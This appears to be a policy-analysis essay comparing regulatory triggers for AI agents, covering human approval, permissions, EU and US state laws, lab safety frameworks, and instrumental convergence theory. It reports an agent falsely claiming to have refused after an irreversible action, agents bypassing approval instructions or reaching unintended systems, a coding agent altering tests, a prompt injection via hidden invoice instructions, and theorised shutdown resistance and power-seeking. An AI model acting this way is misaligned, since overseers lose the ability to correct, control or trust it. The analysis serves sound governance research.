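Oversight does help in some settings. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) compared people using manipulative web pages on their own with people supervising an agent that used them. Supervision helped people avoid the manipulation but narrowed their attention and added to their mental effort, according to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026).

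Better requests may help too. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge requests from an agent, half of them unsafe:

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
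| The same facts, with the combined consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Giving people more information produced the clearest gain. The further improvement from spelling out the consequence could be chance, since each version had only 20 participants.

Agents can also ask for approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that running Claude Code in a sandbox reduced requests by 84%. An agent can also ask its user to approve a whole plan. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Users probably reject some plans because they prefer a different approach rather than because they see danger, but the rejections suggest that people read the plans.

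IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject actions and how quickly they decide. A low rejection rate may mean that reviewers approve everything automatically, or that the agent behaves well. A company could find out which by occasionally inserting a fake dangerous request, as the researchers did in the experiment with paid testers.

These findings weaken the case for approval as a safeguard more than the case for the action-scope trigger. The trigger can still identify the right actions even if people then approve them without proper scrutiny. For the most dangerous actions, though, removing the system's permission is safer than requiring approval. A reviewer might catch one dangerous payment in seven, while a properly enforced spending cap would stop every payment above the limit.

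### Small actions that add up

Judging actions one at a time can miss a harm that builds up over several. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, which lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor and the email tool, and the file name looks ordinary, but the email would reveal the invoice data the user wanted to keep private.

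Tests suggest that harm from a series of individually plausible actions is common. *SABER* (2026) tested coding agents in simulated projects and found such harm in 21.0% of runs on average, ranging from 5.7% to 37.6% depending on the model.

For money, a fairly simple remedy is to limit the daily total. If the translator lets her agent make any payment below $20, it could make 100 payments of $19 and spend $1,900. With a daily limit of $60, it could make only three of these payments a day.

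Checks on information are more elaborate, because the software has to track where each file's contents came from. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that does this and detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could also block actions, it reduced the share of harmful actions that one agent carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%. A statement of the combined consequence didn't always help people reviewing requests. When a violation depended on a connection across several steps, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw that statement or only the full log.

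The problem is harder when many agents or users are involved. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that acceptable outputs and actions can add up to severe harm when they are repeated or when they slightly affect large populations. The paper offers its scenario as an illustration, not as evidence that this usually happens.

In a more concrete example from IMDA, pricing agents at competing companies could watch one another's prices and settle on higher ones without anyone telling them to collude. Each company is allowed to change its prices and can change them back the next day, so no single action would need approval. An action-scope trigger applied to one agent at a time would miss the harm, and somebody would have to watch the whole market to detect it.

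### Advice can do harm too

A system that only gives advice can take almost no actions itself, but people may act on what it tells them. The states suing OpenAI allege that harm came about this way, and the Maven software only recommended targets in Iran. A trigger based only on what each system could do by itself would have put both under light oversight.

Supporters could count giving advice as an action, but if every answer counted, the trigger would cover all chatbots and no longer separate dangerous systems from harmless ones. A narrower rule would count a recommendation only when the person receiving it has little time or reason to refuse. That rule would cover Maven, given the pace of the first day's strikes.

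This view could also cover some office systems that look safe as designed. In another of IMDA's case studies, agents at a subsidiary of the Singaporean bank OCBC draft memos on where customers' wealth came from, and people make the decisions. This limits what the agents can do if the reviewers check the drafts carefully. If they accept nearly all of them without reading closely, the agents are effectively deciding. The bank could test this by adding errors to a few drafts and seeing whether reviewers catch them.

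This rule still wouldn't help someone who asks a chatbot for medical advice at home, where no one reviews the answer and the chatbot has no permissions to revoke. A domain trigger fits that case better because it would apply stricter rules to medical advice whether or not the system can act.

### Permissions that keep widening

Useful agents tend to gain permissions. A translator who trusts her agent to pay small bills may soon let it pay larger ones because approving them is tedious. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let it run some commands without asking. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of the rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

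Users can give an agent wider permissions and still pay attention to what it does. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, summarizing an Anthropic study, reports that experienced users let the agent work alone for longer but also interrupt it more often. Interrupting the agent can limit the damage from a slow mistake, such as a badly planned program, but it can't recall an email the agent has already sent.

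The best reply is that a new permission, like any other significant change to a system, should prompt a new safety check. Permissions can also expire, and IMDA recommends tying them to a period or a session. In its case study of Tencent's coding agent, permission to edit files ends with the session by default, but permission to run a command can be permanent for that command or project.

Some agents have very wide permissions from the start. For example, an agent that operates a computer through its screen can do nearly anything a person could do there. Putting every such agent under heavy oversight would cause many false alarms. Oversight should depend on which accounts the computer can reach, because an agent can do far less damage on a computer with no saved passwords and no access to company files.

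### Limits have to hold

The argument depends on the difference between telling an agent not to do something and preventing it from doing so. Yue told her OpenClaw agent to wait for approval, but the instruction was only text, and the software lost it. IMDA's guidance on OpenClaw advises enforcing approval through the system itself where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction.

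An agent's own account of its restraint isn't reliable either. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tested whether agents refrain from acting when they should, found cases in which an agent took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. A company that relied on the agent's final message would record these cases as successes. The paper's evaluation therefore checks the agent's tool use as well as its message to the user.

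Another of IMDA's case studies describes stronger enforcement. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company, uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each run, the head of human resources authorizes a maximum total transfer. Separate hardware checks each action against this authorization and blocks anything outside it. The agent never sees employees' salaries or bank details, so an attacker can't trick it into revealing them.

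Limiting an agent's permissions protects the payroll only if the limits are right and there is no other route to the money. Permissions describe what an agent is supposed to be able to reach, but during tests in 2026 some AI models got into outside computers that their testers had not meant them to reach. IMDA recommends attempting forbidden actions before deployment to check whether the controls stop them. It also recommends that software refuse an action by default when the person who should approve it can't be reached.

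## Triggers now in law and company policy, compared on the same systems

Singapore's framework takes account of each agent's permissions, but it is guidance rather than law. The main AI laws in Europe and the United States use triggers that are easier to establish: what people use a system for, how much computing power went into training it, and how much money its developer makes. The triggers in AI companies' own safety policies are mostly based on what a model can do. None of these rules uses self-set goals as its trigger, though a 2025 New York bill came close to doing so.

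### Uses and computing power in the EU

Under the EU AI Act, the heaviest duties for systems on sale depend on what the system is used for. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the uses that make a stand-alone system high-risk. The Act's list also includes systems that public authorities use to grant or reclaim benefits, so it would probably cover the Dutch childcare model if the tax authority introduced it today. A second high-risk group is AI built into products that already fall under safety law, such as medical devices.

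The Act exempts a system with a listed use if it does only minor or preparatory work and poses no significant risk, unless it profiles people. A program that converts job applications to a common format could be exempt from the heavy duties, but one that ranks the applicants could not. The exemption prevents some of the false alarms that a trigger based on use alone would cause.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, but an amendment in force since 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products, the date is now 2 August 2028. The delay gives a standards committee time to publish technical standards for compliance, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

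Human oversight is one of the delayed duties. The amended text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. For some biometric identification systems, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border work.

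Suppose one hiring system ranks applicants for a recruiter who reads every application, and another rejects applicants overnight without human review. Both are high-risk under the EU AI Act because they are used for hiring, and Article 14 would require more oversight of the second because it is more autonomous. But autonomy only affects how much oversight a high-risk system needs. An agent that manages someone's household bills unsupervised for months would fall outside Article 14, because paying bills isn't a listed high-risk use.

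A separate trigger applies to general-purpose models, which are presumed to pose systemic risk if their training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. According to the recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, it should weigh factors such as the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can access. For models that power agents, the European Commission says autonomy or tool use can be decisive. This brings some of the action-scope view into the law, but developers can't be sure in advance whether a model will be designated, whereas they can be sure whether it exceeds the training threshold.

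The Act mentions objectives only in its definition of AI, which covers systems with "explicit or implicit objectives". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) describe explicit objectives as goals that the developer encodes directly. Implicit objectives can be deduced from a system's behaviour and may come from its training data or its interaction with its environment, so they might even include goals the system sets itself. However, the definition only determines whether software counts as AI. An email spam filter also meets it, and having an implicit objective doesn't move a system into a stricter category.

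### Size, computing power and incidents in three US states

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share most of their wording. Each defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU threshold. The count includes pre-training and later training, but not the computation used to run the model.

Every developer of a frontier model must publish a basic report before releasing it, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have further duties, including publishing a safety framework and following it. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three laws, which differ mainly in timing and audits:

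| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with the framework and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |

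The revenue threshold has little to do with danger. If two companies trained identical models, the one with $600 million in revenue would have to publish a safety framework and the one with $400 million would not. California's legislators accepted this to spare smaller companies. They write in the law's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that smaller developers' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that more legislation may then be needed. The law also requires a state department to review the definitions every year, considering how early a developer can know that it is covered and whether outsiders can check.

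The rules on incidents come closer to what a model actually does. All three laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act such as theft or murder, without meaningful human oversight;
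- evaded the control of its developer or user.

A developer must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorized access to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of the model that causes death or injury;
- deception by the model to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

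None of the laws defines "loss of control", and the injury requirement excludes many incidents. Suppose an agent built on a frontier model keeps trading after its user tells it to stop, and loses $40 million. The developer would not have to report this, because nobody is hurt, the loss is well below $1 billion, and the agent hasn't deceived its developer. The narrow scope is partly deliberate. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually result in harm. That spares developers from reporting minor malfunctions, but officials may not hear about a serious loss of control until somebody is injured.

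The rule on deception doesn't require an injury. A model that deceives its developer may well have a goal the developer doesn't want, so this rule is the closest current state laws come to a goal-formation trigger. But it would apply equally to a model that hid a forbidden shortcut in order to finish an assigned task. According to PYMNTS, a proposed federal law, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would also cover attempts to evade human oversight and give companies seven days to report them.

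### New York's abandoned clause

An earlier version of New York's law had a trigger much closer to goal formation. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) listed a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as one kind of reportable safety incident. The behaviour also had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

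The shop agent's history of shop signs and its request for a larger advertising budget would both have met the first condition, since nobody asked for either. The clause didn't distinguish self-set goals from derived subgoals, or even from tasks a company had scheduled without a user's request. The condition about critical harm would have excluded all these harmless cases, so it would have done the most to limit what the clause covered.

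The bill also defined AI as systems that work towards "human-defined objectives". A developer could have argued that a system pursuing only objectives it had set itself wasn't AI under the law, even though a goal-formation trigger would most need to cover that kind of system.

The New York State Legislature has since repealed this text. The replacement, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses "explicit or implicit objectives" in its definition and has the same four kinds of incident as California's law. It also drops the original's ban on large developers deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The original covered smaller models trained to imitate a frontier model if that training cost more than $5 million, but the replacement drops this provision too, so a copy with similar abilities can now go uncovered if it falls below the computing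 threshold.

### What companies test for

The state laws use computing power and revenue to determine which developers must write a safety framework, but they let each developer choose the capability thresholds in it. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer promises extra precautions.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level in any area needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. For self-improvement, a model counts as High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a skilled mid-career engineer as an assistant. It can count as Critical if AI speeds progress up to five times the 2024 rate and keeps it there for several months.

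Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 includes a threshold for models that understand their situation well enough, and can act stealthily enough, to undermine human control. A model could cross this threshold without having any goal of its own. Microsoft's draft code has no threshold.

Anthropic has a threshold for AI-accelerated research, which the March 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* set at two years of progress in one year, based on the average pace from 2018 to 2024. Anthropic estimated that the effective computing power behind the leading model grew about 35-fold a year in that period. Two years of such growth would multiply it by 35 × 35 = 1,225, which the policy rounded to 1,000. Either observed or projected growth of that size could meet the threshold.

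In November 2026 Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress "based on what we expect from future models", rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A trigger based on a forecast gives more warning than one that applies only after the event, but it is harder for outsiders to check because they would have to assess the company's expectations as well as its models.

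This threshold does not depend on who chooses the research. A laboratory would reach it even if people assigned every experiment, as long as AI agents carried them out fast enough. Under the 2025 policy, goals came in after capability. If a model could do the work of a junior researcher, Anthropic would have to identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. That order is sensible, because a company can test a model's research ability fairly directly, and the result shows whether a bad goal would matter.

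OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on a different basis. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the company had dropped the planned October release and that its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. Those tests look at how a model behaves as well as what it can do. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks.

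This may lend some support to the goal-formation trigger, because a model that strays from its task may be pursuing a goal nobody assigned. It may also be taking a forbidden route to an assigned goal, as a coding agent does if it changes a test instead of fixing the program. OpenAI didn't need to decide which explanation was right before delaying the release. A test for unauthorized actions would catch both cases, and it's probably easier to carry out than a test for where a goal came from.

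### Proposals that combine conditions

Researchers have proposed triggers that combine several properties of an agent. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) proposes the strictest, which would forbid developers to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents". These are systems designed to produce plans and to prefer the plans they expect to best serve a given goal over a long period.

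The length of the period matters because it affects whether preparation pays off. Suppose an agent can earn 10 points a day by starting its task at once. Alternatively, it can spend five days gaining access to more computers and then earn 15 a day:

| Period the agent plans for | Starts at once | Gains access first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 100 | 75 |
| 15 days | 150 | 150 |
| 30 days | 300 | 375 |

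With these invented numbers, an agent that plans more than 15 days ahead has a reason to acquire computers first, whether a person or the agent itself chose the task.

Cohen and colleagues don't think testing can make capable agents of this kind safe. An agent that recognizes a test could behave well until it is over, and a test that gave the agent a real chance to escape control would itself be dangerous. They therefore propose that regulators control the resources needed to build such agents, including powerful models that a developer could train further. The proposal covers agents that plan over the long term and are sufficiently capable, but it uses resources as a stand-in for capability, which gives it some of the weaknesses of a compute trigger. It would also miss a high-speed trading program, which can do damage without planning beyond the next few minutes.

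Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, avoid a sharp line between agents and other software. They identify four characteristics that tend to make a system more agentic, each a matter of degree. Applied to two systems as an illustration, they look like this:

| Characteristic | Meaning | Benefits-fraud model | Personal agent told to keep its user's finances in order |
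|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | People give it a goal without specifying how to reach it | High, because it works out the warning signs from past cases | High |
| Directness of impact | It affects the world without a person in between | Low if officials properly check each case | High if it can make payments |
| Goal-directedness | Its designers built or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective | High | Moderate, because "in order" is hard to measure |
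| Long-term planning | It makes decisions that depend on one another over time | Low, because it scores each claim separately | Moderate |

A regulator could require approval for systems that score high on directness and on at least one other characteristic. That would cover the personal agent but not the fraud model. Chan and colleagues offer the characteristics as a way to anticipate harm, but they don't supply the cut-offs a law would need. They also stress that calling a system agentic doesn't relieve the people who build and use it of responsibility.

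Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) come closer to a practical scale in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. They rate agents by level on four dimensions:

- autonomy, or how far an agent can act without outside direction or control;
- efficacy, or how much it can affect its environment;
- goal complexity, or how complicated the goals it can pursue are;
- generality, or how wide a range of tasks and settings it can handle.

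The ratings together form a profile that regulators could match their rules to. Efficacy depends partly on whether an agent acts in a simulation, through people and digital tools, or directly in the physical world. A program's profile can therefore change when someone connects it to the internet, even though its code and goals stay the same.

The three proposals rate an agent on how it pursues its goals, how far ahead it plans or how complex its goals are. An agent that plans a year ahead towards a complex goal would get the same rating on those properties whether or not a person had assigned the goal.

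### Six systems under four triggers

The following comparison is an illustration, with details chosen to show where the triggers differ:

1. A small stockbroker's trading program follows fixed rules and places orders without approval. A fault could bankrupt the firm.
2. A government agency's benefits-fraud model scores claims. Officials nearly always stop payments to families with high scores.
3. A personal agent can spend everything in its user's bank account. It runs on a frontier model from a large developer.
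4. A coding agent can change or delete an online shop's live customer database. It runs on a small model from a start-up.
5. An open-ended research system invents its own projects, which no person assigned and which serve no assigned goal. It runs on a large developer's frontier model, on an isolated computer, and can only write reports on harmless subjects.
6. The same research system has an internet connection and can run programs on other computers.

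The self-set-goal and open-endedness triggers follow the earlier definitions. The action-scope trigger applies if a system can, without a person's approval, do something seriously harmful and hard to reverse. The last trigger applies if the system runs on a model that meets the computing threshold in the US state laws and the model's developer meets the revenue threshold in those laws.

| System | Dangerous? | Self-set goals | Open-endedness | Action scope | Computing power and developer size |
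|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading program | Yes | Miss | Miss | Caught | Miss |
| Benefits-fraud model | Yes | Miss | Miss | Miss | Miss |
| Personal agent with payment access | Yes | Miss | Miss | Caught | Caught |
| Coding agent with a live database | Yes | Miss | Miss | Caught | Miss |
| Research system, isolated | Hardly | False alarm | False alarm | Left alone | False alarm |
| Research system, online | Yes | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
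| **Misses** | | **4** | **4** | **1** | **3** |
| **False alarms** | | **1** | **1** | **0** | **1** |

The totals depend on which systems are compared, and this selection favours the action-scope trigger. Four of the six systems can take drastic actions without approval, and all four are dangerous. But many real systems with drastic permissions are harmless. A company's backup program may be able to overwrite every file on its disks and still have run for ten years without a fault. An action-scope trigger would flag it anyway, which would be acceptable if the company only had to keep logs but unreasonable if it had to get a licence.

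Regardless of the totals, only the action-scope trigger separates the isolated version of the research system from the one that can reach other people's computers. The other three triggers give the same result for both because the two versions have the same goals, inventiveness and underlying model.

The first two triggers give the same result for every system only because nobody assigned the research system's projects. If someone gave it a broad enough instruction, the projects would count as derived subgoals. The self-set-goal trigger would then no longer cover the online version, but the open-endedness trigger still would. A developer could therefore avoid a goal-formation rule just by rewording an instruction.

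None of the four triggers covers the fraud model, which takes no drastic action itself, has an assigned goal and needs little computing power. An action-scope trigger would cover the model only if it also applied to recommendations that people rarely refuse. The EU's use-based trigger is simpler here because it covers the model however carefully officials read its scores. But it would not cover the trading program, because share trading isn't a listed use.

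The computing-power trigger covers the personal agent, but the resulting duties may not help its user. The state laws require the model's developer to publish a framework and report incidents, but they don't require anyone to cap the agent's payments. A trigger can therefore pick out the right system and still put the duty on the wrong company. The same trigger misses the coding agent. It would cover the agent if the start-up switched to a frontier model, even though the agent would have the same access to the database and might make fewer mistakes.

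Supporters of the first two triggers can reasonably reply that flagging the isolated research system is an early warning rather than a false alarm. The system is harmless until someone connects it, but an action-scope trigger might apply only at that moment, when it's too late to spend a month testing. If the system's goals or inventiveness had already put it under closer watch, people would know more about it before connecting it.

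That is a reasonable argument for light duties, such as registering the isolated system and keeping records of its projects. But if every new permission required a safety check, the laboratory would have to test the research system before connecting it, and the online shop would have to test the coding agent before giving it access to the live database. The first two triggers would not flag the coding agent.

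## Whether a catastrophe requires a system to have goals of its own

A regulator could reject a goal-formation trigger for coding agents and benefit models and still want one to guard against the catastrophe its supporters fear, a system that nobody can stop. The case for that has to rest largely on theory. The best-known theory poses a problem for the trigger because it implies that almost any goal, including one a person assigned, could give a capable system reason to prevent people from switching it off.

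### How a chess robot could become dangerous

The standard example comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he warned that a sufficiently powerful chess robot would resist a shutdown, copy itself to other machines and steal resources. He gave the reasoning in more detail in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013):

1. The robot's only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players.
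2. If somebody unplugs it, it wins no more games, so it has reason to prevent that.
3. If the person seems likely to keep trying, it has reason to stop that person permanently.
4. Computing power and money would help it win, so it has reason to get more of both, if necessary by breaking into computers or robbing banks.
5. Its goal counts only chess games, so nothing in the goal weighs against theft or murder.

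Every harmful aim on this list is a derived subgoal. The robot never adopts a final goal beyond the one its designers assigned. Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives" and expects a system to act on them unless something explicitly counteracts them.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) generalized the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain intermediate aims would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples are survival, keeping one's final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Bostrom combines this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. For example, a highly intelligent system could have counting grains of sand as its only final goal.

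Popular versions of Bostrom's argument often omit his conditions. An agent has reason to survive only if its goal extends into the future and it can help achieve that goal later. It may have no reason to gather resources if they are too hard to obtain or if competitors already hold them.

### Hinton's carbon dioxide example

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, made a similar argument in September 2026. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports his example of an AI told to reduce atmospheric carbon dioxide. Hinton said a moderately intelligent system would conclude that the best way is to get rid of people, but a really smart one would realize that people wanted less carbon dioxide so they could live in a better world.

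凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿警告：AI可能会自己推导目标，这很可怕* (2026) reported an earlier version of the example in August, in which the system was smart enough to work out that it should eliminate humanity. By September, Hinton allowed the second possibility, that still greater intelligence might prevent this mistake. But a system can understand what people meant without giving it any weight, and Hinton said present systems are mainly concerned with achieving whatever goal people give them. He added that a far more intelligent system would often take control simply because that is how to get things done.

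Hinton explained his worry by saying that people give AI systems goals and the systems derive others from them. The August report introduces this worry as AI developing goals of its own, which makes it sound like an argument for a goal-formation trigger. Derived goals do count as a system's own under Bengio's definition, but a trigger based on self-set goals would miss both the carbon dioxide system and the one in Bengio's climate scenario.

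### Counting the goals that favour staying on

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a mathematical result that supports part of Omohundro and Bostrom's informal argument.

A robot stands in a corridor. If it turns left, it reaches a switch that turns it off for good. If it turns right, it can go to the kitchen, the library or the workshop, and it will stay for ever in whichever room it picks. Suppose its goal is some ranking of these four end states, without ties. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible rankings:

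| End state ranked first | Number of rankings | Best turn |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 6 | Left |
| Kitchen | 6 | Right |
| Library | 6 | Right |
| Workshop | 6 | Right |

Turning right is best for 18 of the 24 goals, although none of them assigns any special value to survival. If the designers locked two of the rooms, each branch would lead to one end state and be best for half the goals. With 99 rooms, turning right would be best for 99% of goals.

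The theorem generalizes this count. Any assignment of rewards to end states can be shuffled in every possible way to produce a set of goals. If one branch offers a copy of everything the other offers, and more, at least as many of these goals favour the larger branch as the smaller one. Shutdown usually lies on the smaller branch because nothing else can follow it. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, where death leads to a single "game over" screen and staying alive keeps thousands of outcomes available. Most possible goals therefore favour staying alive, including goals unrelated to the game's usual score.

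The proof never uses the origin of the goal. It covers a ranking that a programmer wrote just as it covers one that the robot somehow invented. It does, however, make several strong assumptions:

- The agent always acts in the best possible way for its goal, which trained systems rarely do in complicated settings.
- There is a finite number of situations, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
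- The agent maximizes its average reward over unlimited time, so a long or costly route to an end state makes no difference.
- "Most goals" means most of the shuffled versions, with each one counting equally.

The last assumption matters most for real systems, because designers don't pick goals at random. They could choose one of the six rankings that put "off" first, or make the ranking depend on whether someone has asked the robot to stop. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but think one that creates no bad incentives may be hard to find. They also don't claim to know when large-scale power-seeking could become plausible, or when an agent that gains power would take it from others.

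### Why an agent might never replace its final goal

Bostrom's list of useful intermediate aims includes keeping one's final goals, which creates a separate difficulty for the trigger. Suppose an agent whose final goal is to make paperclips considers rewriting itself to make staples instead. It expects to make 1,000 paperclips if it keeps its goal, and 1,000 staples but no paperclips if it switches. It judges both plans by its current goal, so switching scores zero. Omohundro applies the same reasoning to the chess robot, which would resist even being made to value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

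An agent's existing goals sometimes give it a reason to change them. It might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal so that others will make deals with it, or delete part of a complicated goal that takes up too much storage. Omohundro imagines a criminal system that accepts law-abiding goals to avoid imprisonment. A regulator would have to decide whether a goal adopted for such reasons counts as self-set or derived.

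Apart from such cases, a trigger based on new final goals might never fire. The chess robot, for example, could rob a bank without any change to the final goal its designers gave it.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. An agent acts irrationally if it has a goal and doesn't take the necessary means to it. But an agent that switches from making paperclips to making staples no longer has the paperclip goal, so its failure to make paperclips isn't irrational. It never has the goal while failing to take the necessary means to it.

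A defender in an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* answers that developers will probably build systems that judge the future by their present values, because people are roughly like that and such systems are useful. Such an agent would count a future full of staples as a failure when deciding whether to switch goals. This seems right about that kind of agent, but it makes whether goals are stable depend on how the agent is designed. An agent that cared only about achieving whatever goal it had at the time would not have this reason to protect its present goal.

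### Totschnig's reply

Totschnig rejects the claim that a rational agent's final goal must stay fixed. He argues that a goal depends on how the agent understands the world, and that a system with general intelligence will keep revising that understanding.

One consequence is that a system may have to decide what its goal means. A system with the goal of making paperclips could decide that objects don't count as paperclips if there is no paper left and nobody to use it, and stop long before turning both into paperclips. Stating the goal in technical language doesn't remove the problem, because that language depends on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. An engineer today whose instructions mentioned phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things, would have to decide what the writer would have wanted.

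Totschnig counts such reinterpretation as full autonomy for all practical purposes. A regulator might disagree, since the goal's wording is the same and the system is still trying to follow it. Yet the results could be as surprising as those of a new goal. A trigger based on self-set goals would therefore need a rule for when a new reading of an instruction becomes a new objective. Courts have argued about similar questions over constitutions for centuries.

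Totschnig also argues that a general intelligence would understand that a goal needs some value to justify it. If it found no such value behind making paperclips, it would drop the goal and adopt one it considered valid. He compares this with a person who gives up a political cause to care for a family because her outlook has changed. Those who think such a system would keep its original goal answer that people are a poor model, since evolution left them with conflicting desires and no single final goal to protect.

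Totschnig's argument from justification is the weaker of his two. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and a system could have all of these without changing its goal when it discovers that the goal lacks a justification. A reply on Ethics Blog (2022) suggests that Totschnig projects a human self-image onto AI. Still, he only needs to show that a general intelligence *could* revise its final goal, and his opponents haven't ruled that out. If he is right, a goal-formation trigger would have something to detect. By his own reasoning, though, people couldn't predict which values the system would adopt, so they would have little idea whether the new goal was worse.

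### How much follows from instrumental convergence

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent has random desires and asks what it would probably do. He first distinguishes what is useful to have from what is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people with most of their plans, but few people try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. Likewise, an agent whose only desire is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources, since that would delay the delivery.

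Gallow finds that random desires make an agent somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, to keep its present desires, and to make choices that leave it with more options later. He finds no general tendency to seek survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence, and he concludes that the convergence thesis is "mostly false".

His result on keeping desires supports Bostrom. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and then choose between A and B, or change them in a way that will lead it to choose A. Two of the three possible outcomes involve keeping its desires. If each outcome is equally likely to be the one it likes best, it keeps its desires two times out of three.

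The result on later choices also fits the corridor example, where Gallow's agent would probably turn right. But Gallow denies that this is a drive to survive. In his example, an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Roulette leads to more possible choices, so an agent with random desires will probably play, despite a one in six chance of death. Killing humanity isn't necessarily like turning right either, because a world without people might give an agent fewer decisions to make.

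Others doubt that the tendency to seek power would be strong enough to cause a catastrophe. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne observe that a country can seek power without destroying all its rivals, perhaps because it gives some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reviews the leading defences of the instrumental convergence thesis and concludes that none establishes a version strong enough to show that AI would disempower humanity.

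Defenders can answer that companies don't build systems with random goals. 80,000 Hours' *Loss of control* predicts that developers will build systems with long-term goals because these would be so useful, and gives the example of an AI chief executive whose goal is to improve a company's long-term performance. Survival, money and influence would help with that goal far more than with fetching milk. This is a good answer to the calculation about random desires, but it relies on a forecast about what companies will build instead of a general law. Gallow thinks the question needs careful empirical work on the desires future systems are likely to have.

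Critics objected in October 2026 that instrumental convergence is too vague to predict anything. If a model resists shutdown, that seems to confirm the thesis, but if it accepts shutdown, proponents can always say it isn't capable enough yet. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the argument for the thesis also needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. A second computer might raise the chess robot's chance of winning from 99.90% to 99.91%, and it's unclear whether so small a gain gives the robot much reason to steal one.

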